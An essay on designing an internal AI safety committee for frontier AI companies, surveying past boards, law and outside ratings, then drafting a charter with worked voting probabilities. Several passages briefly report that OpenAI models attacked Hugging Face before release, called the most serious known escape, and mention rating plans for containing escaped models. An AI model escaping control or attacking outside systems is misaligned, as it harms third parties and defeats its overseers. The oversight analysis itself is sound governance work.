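The other large companies have published less about who can stop a release. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had internal councils approve the response when a model neared a dangerous level of ability. Microsoft's framework from the same month gave the decision to executives or their delegates, and Meta's left it to senior decision-makers. In August 2025, xAI planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks. None of the four described a committee of outsiders with the power to stop a release.

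An internal safety committee can work only if people wait for its review. OpenAI and Microsoft used to run a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before release. A witness in Musk's lawsuit testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to follow its safety process reliably before models became more powerful.

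### Three earlier boards of outsiders

Technology companies have tried outside advisers before. In 2016, DeepMind appointed nine unpaid reviewers to examine its health business, and they published annual reports on it. The panel ended after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb that business. In 2019, Google set up an eight-member advisory council on AI ethics. Employees protested against one of its members, and Google dissolved the council after about a week, before it had reviewed anything.

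The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer and had some influence. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, following a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

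All three companies could close their boards or ignore them. Axon's case suggests that resigning publicly can have more effect than giving advice, at least if many members resign together. But members can resign only once, and the company then loses the people who were willing to object.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the state's main law on advanced AI, doesn't require companies to have a safety committee. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which must cover the internal governance they use to make sure they follow it. They must also report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to TensorFeed. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, stressed "how low the floor SB 53 sets is" in a Fortune article (2026). His group had accused OpenAI of breaking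 the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

A company breaks the law if it fails to follow the plan it published, which gives it a reason to promise little. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. For example, the new document doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI says it will keep using both documents and that the older one covers practices that go beyond the law. That may be true, but the company probably faces much less legal risk if it breaks the older one.

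In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Rules that did so could still make AI safer.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires safety plans and incident reports but leaves companies to design their own oversight. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign it must make a supervisory board, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing how they manage serious risks, and must give that body enough resources. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. It also doesn't require the body to have the power to stop a release.

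US law bars an institution's officials from overturning an IRB's refusal to approve a study. None of these rules gives an AI committee the same protection. OpenAI's memorandum comes closest, but it is an agreement with one company.

### What outside ratings measure

Outside groups have started to grade companies' safety arrangements. The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Its account of the boards is useful, but it was written by people campaigning against the arrangement, and it seems to contain at least one mistake. It says OpenAI dissolved the preparedness team right before the Hugging Face incident, but the Financial Times dated the disputed change to several weeks after the attack.

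A second rating, by Guidelight AI Standards, compared five companies' plans for containing models that escape control. OpenAI scored highest, and Anthropic and Meta lowest, according to a summary by the wallet company Cobo. The criteria included monitoring, ways to halt a model and outside audits. OpenAI may have earned its score by improving its plans after the Hugging Face attack. But it also had arguably the most serious known escape, which is a good reason not to treat a rating of written plans as a measure of safety.

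## Writing the charter of an internal AI safety committee

A charter sets out who sits on a committee, what the committee may see and what it can stop. The charter drafted below creates a committee of five, three of them from outside the company, and lets any two members put a model on hold. The board of directors can lift the hold if it gives its reasons in writing, but executives can't.

Some clauses have stronger evidence behind them than others. A randomised experiment supports the clause on appointment and pay, though it concerned pollution audits. The clause on shareholdings is based on thousands of recorded votes. Most of the other clauses are based on testimony, single cases or reasoning, so a company should expect to revise them.

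### What earlier designs tested

Several researchers have proposed oversight bodies for AI companies, but hardly anyone has tested one. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, cover nearly every design choice, from how members join to whether the company can overrule them. They list options and reason about the likely effects. They say it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. A separate body can sign a contract with the company, but a company that ignores that body faces, at worst, liability for breach of contract. An internal committee therefore depends on the directors' support, unless the company has also made a promise to somebody outside, as OpenAI has to California's attorney general.

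Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes a team that reports to the directors on whether the company's risk management works. The studies he cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but all come from other industries. He warns that senior managers can informally capture such a team, and that few people know both AI and auditing. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues judge that auditing governance, including release decisions and powers to override them, would cost less and cause less disruption than auditing models. An audit team could check that the company follows the safety committee's charter, but it couldn't replace the committee.

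Some organisations already have committees that review algorithms. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). Eight reported having such a board. Five of the eight boards could decide whether a system went ahead, and all five were in health care or finance. The boards at a technology company and a government body could only advise. Thirteen of the 17 interviewees named tension with profit as an obstacle to responsible AI.

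Hadley and colleagues conclude that these boards are among the more effective approaches, but this conclusion reflects practitioners' opinions. The interviewees struggled to define success. One who worked in finance suggested defining it as the absence of public failures, but a careless board could also achieve that by luck.

Stanford University went further and tried out a new Ethics and Society Review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. A Stanford institute that funds AI research withheld each grant until the researchers had described their project's risks to society and a panel had reviewed their plans for reducing them. The panel considered 41 proposals, asked for further work on 16 and eventually supported all 41.

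The lead researchers on 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design. The survey had no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. When interviewers asked 16 researchers for details, only four could name a concrete change. The panel also had an easier task than a release committee, since most projects were at an early stage and easy to change. The funder kept the final decision.

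In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for a power to veto military and other abusive uses of AI research. Those holding the veto would use it only when a project crossed a threshold set in advance. They would decide collectively, hear appeals and be protected from retaliation. These are sensible features, but the only test is a toy model that assumes much of its conclusion. Without a veto, the model gives the enforceability of a rule as α^(n−1)/n, where n is the number of actors involved and α is the chance that each one coordinates with the others. With the paper's values of n = 6 and α = 0.95, enforceability is about 13 percent. With a veto, the model assumes enforceability is 100 percent, although real committee members may miss the danger or keep quiet about it.

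### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A DSMB can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't, often using a stopping rule agreed before the trial began. An AI company has no such control group, and experts disagree about how much risk is too much. Comparing a new model with the company's previous one can give a rough idea of whether the new one is more dangerous, but not whether either is safe. Before the committee sees any test results, it should therefore write down which results would lead to a hold. It will have to update these thresholds often because, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

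The people at risk are different too. Participants in a trial normally consent to its risks, and researchers track what happens to them. An AI model can harm people who have never used it, and the company may never hear about them. Bernstein and colleagues point out that, under US rules, IRBs should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A company that copied an IRB's remit would therefore leave out much of what its committee should consider.

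A model can also do harm before release, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught that incident. Apollo evaluates models and would benefit from earlier access, but its argument fits the facts. The committee's powers must therefore cover testing and internal use as well as release.

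AI companies also work much faster than hospitals. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. A committee that took 18 weeks, as two university IRBs did, would still be reviewing one model when the next was ready. OpenAI released a successor to the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra within about two months. An AI committee needs to follow a model from early in training, and its charter must specify what happens if the committee runs out of time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down OpenAI's release procedure because it was unclear when the company makes release decisions and whether it revisits them.

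Staff at AI companies often receive part of their pay in shares, while most IRB members have no stake in the sponsor. Outsiders with no ties to the company are also hard to find. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because of these ties. That standard seems too strict, because it would rule out many of the people who understand the subject. But such ties are a good reason not to take all the outside members from one organisation.

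A safety committee can't publish everything it learns. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. But secrecy can also hide that a company ignored its committee.

OpenAI's terms for Apollo, one of four outside groups assessing its models, offer a partial solution. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers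 worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised.

### How many outsiders and how many votes

Charters usually set out membership and voting rules in separate clauses, but a company has to choose them together. An example with invented figures shows why.

Suppose a committee has three insiders and two outsiders. Each member spots a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Pressure from management never silences the outsiders, but in 30 percent of cases it silences all three insiders, which has the same effect as three votes for release.

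Under majority rule, a hold needs three votes. Without pressure, the chance that at least three of the five members spot a dangerous model is:

(10 × 0.8³ × 0.2²) + (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

Under pressure, only two members can object, so the committee cannot hold a model. It therefore catches 0.7 × 0.942, or about 66 percent, of dangerous models. It also wrongly holds about 0.6 percent of safe models, by the same calculation with 0.8 replaced by 0.1 and 0.2 by 0.9.

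Now suppose any two members can impose a hold. Without pressure, they fail to do so only if nobody spots the danger or just one person does, so the chance of a hold is:

1 − 0.2⁵ − (5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴) = 0.993

When there is pressure, both outsiders must spot the danger, and the probability of that is 0.8², or 0.64. Overall, the committee catches (0.7 × 0.993) + (0.3 × 0.64), or about 89 percent, of dangerous models, but it also wrongly holds about 6 percent of safe ones.

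The table shows results for five-member committees with different numbers of outsiders. The first figure in each cell is the share of dangerous models caught, and the second is the share of safe models wrongly held.

| Outsiders | Three votes needed for a hold | Two votes needed for a hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66%, 0.6% | 70%, 5.7% |
| 2 | 66%, 0.6% | 89%, 6.0% |
| 3 | 81%, 0.6% | 96%, 6.5% |

Replacing a second insider with an outsider raises the catch rate from 70 to 89 percent under the two-vote rule. It doesn't change the rate under majority rule, because two outsiders still can't impose a hold when the insiders are silent. A company that added a second outsider but kept majority rule could truthfully say its committee had become more independent, even though the committee would catch no additional dangerous models.

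Letting a single member impose a hold would be too strict. With three outsiders on the committee, that rule would hold nearly every dangerous model but also 37 percent of safe ones.

Even the two-vote rule would delay some safe models. If five models in every 100 are dangerous, a committee with three outsiders that moved from majority rule to the two-vote rule would delay about seven more safe models for each extra dangerous one it caught. That is probably worthwhile if the delays are short and the danger is a catastrophe, but a company worried about smaller harms might reasonably prefer majority rule.

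These results depend on the outsiders' expertise, which might be lower than the insiders'. If outsiders spotted only 60 percent of dangerous models, a committee with three of them would catch 87 percent under the two-vote rule and 64 percent under majority rule. The results also depend on members making mistakes independently, which is unlikely because they all read the same file. If all five always reached the same view, a committee with three outsiders would catch 80 percent under either rule, and better information would help more than changing the voting rule.

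### The charter, clause by clause

> 1. The committee has five voting members. Two are employees who did not work on the model and do not report to anyone who did. The other three, including the chair, come from outside the company. An outside member presents each case, and the committee cannot clear a model until all three outside members have voted.

Recordings of IRB meetings are good evidence that the chair and the presenting member shape the discussion, but not that they change decisions. The case for a majority of outside members is based on expert opinion, a British funder's rule and the invented example above.

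Outside members will need to spend much more time on the committee than is usual for such roles. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon's ethics board had only two official meetings a year, which would be far too few for a committee that follows models through training. An AI company should expect to pay outside members for at least a day a week.

> 2. Outside members own no shares in the company, do no other paid work for it, and take no job or contract with it for two years after they leave the committee. Before each decision, the committee's secretary checks employee members' pay and shares and reports them to the other members. No member's bonus depends on a release.

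The largest study of FDA votes found that advisers with ties only to the sponsor tended to vote in its favor, which is good evidence of a link but not of its cause. The charter lets employees on the committee own company shares because they can't outvote two outsiders who want a hold. Anthropic's standard for outside evaluators bars them from owning shares in the company they evaluate.

The ban on later jobs has much weaker support, based on cases like the VIGOR chair's consulting contract with Merck. The two-year length is a guess, and a longer ban could deter good candidates in such a small field.

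> 3. The committee proposes new members, and the board of directors appoints them for a single term of three years. The directors set the members' fees and the committee's budget three years in advance. They can remove a member only for misconduct or neglect of the work, and only by a two-thirds vote, never because of a decision about a model.

The Gujarat audit experiment is the strongest evidence for any clause of the charter. However, it changed more than who chose and paid the auditors, and the auditors took measurements rather than judging risk.

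This clause only partly copies the Gujarat scheme, since the company still pays. Anthropic has the same problem because it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. One company can't create a pool, but it can commit the money early, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content on its platforms.

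The limits on removal follow a recommendation by Schuett and colleagues. With a single term, members don't have to please the directors to be reappointed, but the committee loses experienced people. No medical study seems to have tested either rule.

> 4. The committee has its own analyst, who sees raw test results from early in training and can order more tests. Members can question any employee in private. The review period starts when the committee has a complete file on the exact version the company wants to release. If the period ends without a decision, the model stays on hold.

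Reviewers were given masked data in some NIH trials and were not told of the suspicion at the Countess of Chester. These cases are good evidence that reviewers can lack important information, but weaker evidence about what difference that makes. The case for giving the committee a right to question staff rests on a correlation in US hospitals, where front-line workers' views of safety predicted possible failures but senior managers' views did not.

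Questioning staff helps only if the staff understand what they have built. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that human reviewers' comments per line of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026 in the open-source AI projects it studied. This is only a rough sign of declining attention, since reviewers may check AI-written code in other ways. The paper proposes that auditors ask developers to explain their work without AI help, and that the company pause any release that depends on work its developers can't explain. Nobody has tried this yet, but a safety committee could easily ask the team presenting a model to explain its work in the same way.

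The last sentence of the clause removes an incentive to deliver the file late. Bodkin and colleagues have a similar rule, under which work stays on hold if the audit meeting doesn't happen in time.

> 5. The model's developers and the executives who want to release it can present their case and answer questions. They leave before the committee discusses the model, and nobody tells them how individual members voted. The company must not punish a member for a vote.

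The main evidence for asking executives to leave the room is credible testimony from a single programme, the Women's Health Initiative. The hospital findings on chief medical officers are slight evidence against it, and neither source shows how an executive's presence affects a decision. But asking executives to leave has almost no downside, so weak evidence is enough to justify it.

Secret votes give members limited protection on a committee of five, because executives may guess who objected. Stanford's panel, which had similar worries about relations between colleagues, sent its first comments to researchers anonymously, and its chairs handled all later contact.

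> 6. Any two members can put a hold on a release, on wider use of a model inside the company, or on a test that could affect people outside it. Members consider harm to anyone, including people who do not use the model. The committee decides in advance which test results would justify a hold, and members write down their own views before discussing a case. A hold ends when fewer than two members still object.

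The precedent for letting a committee issue binding refusals is the IRB. The law gives IRBs this power, but it has not been tested as a way of preventing harm. Hadley and colleagues describe health and finance boards that also have it, which at least shows that some organisations can work with such a committee.

The evidence for written views is slightly better and comes from the grant reviewers whose scores converged after discussion. But writing views down won't help an employee who is already afraid to object.

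> 7. Executives can delay a model that the committee has cleared, but they cannot release one that is on hold. The directors can lift a hold by a two-thirds vote in which the company's executives take no part. The hold stays in force until the directors decide. If they lift it, they record their reasons beside the committee's objections, send both to an outside evaluator within a week, and publicly disclose that they lifted the hold.

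The first sentence copies the federal rule for IRBs. The evidence for the outside evaluator's role comes from a single case, the dispute over AstraZeneca's vaccine. The evaluator couldn't stop a release, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions. But a director who knows that an outside expert will read the reasons has to give ones that make sense.

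Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's directors could override an ethics board if they reach the same voting majority as the board did. That rule wouldn't suit this charter, because two votes out of five are enough for a hold, so a minority of directors could lift it.

> 8. After a serious incident, the committee chooses an outside reviewer, writes the question for the reviewer to answer, and passes on every concern staff have raised. It assigns each recommendation it accepts to a named executive, with a deadline. If the committee had cleared the model or test involved, the directors choose the reviewer instead.

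The evidence for using outside reviewers comes mainly from British maternity care, where the reviewers found more lessons than the hospitals had but also used a better method. The rules about the question and the staff's concerns are based on one hospital, the Countess of Chester. The study of managers' visits to hospital units gives moderate support for naming a responsible executive.

> 9. Every year, an outside inspector gives a second panel the files from past decisions, with the outcomes removed, and some files with planted flaws. The inspector reports the results to the directors. The committee publishes the number of holds, how long each lasted and how many the directors lifted.

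The study of paired animal research committees is fairly strong evidence that expert committees can be inconsistent, although these are a different kind of committee. The argument for using planted flaws relies on GAO's small test with a fake device.

A single company will probably make too few decisions for a thorough check. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the work is faulty, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of including at least one faulty piece. If only one piece in 20 is faulty, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. A committee that decides on ten models a year can't provide that many. If it gets one decision in 20 wrong, the second panel would have only a 40 percent chance of finding a mistake in a year's decisions, even if it reviewed all ten and recognised every mistake.

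Schuett and colleagues mention that a central organisation overseeing the boards of several AI companies is a possible remedy. If six companies each sent it ten decisions a year, the chance of finding at least one such mistake would rise to 95 percent. The companies would have to trust the organisation with their test results, which would be difficult for competitors, but it could choose the second panels and share the few available experts between them.
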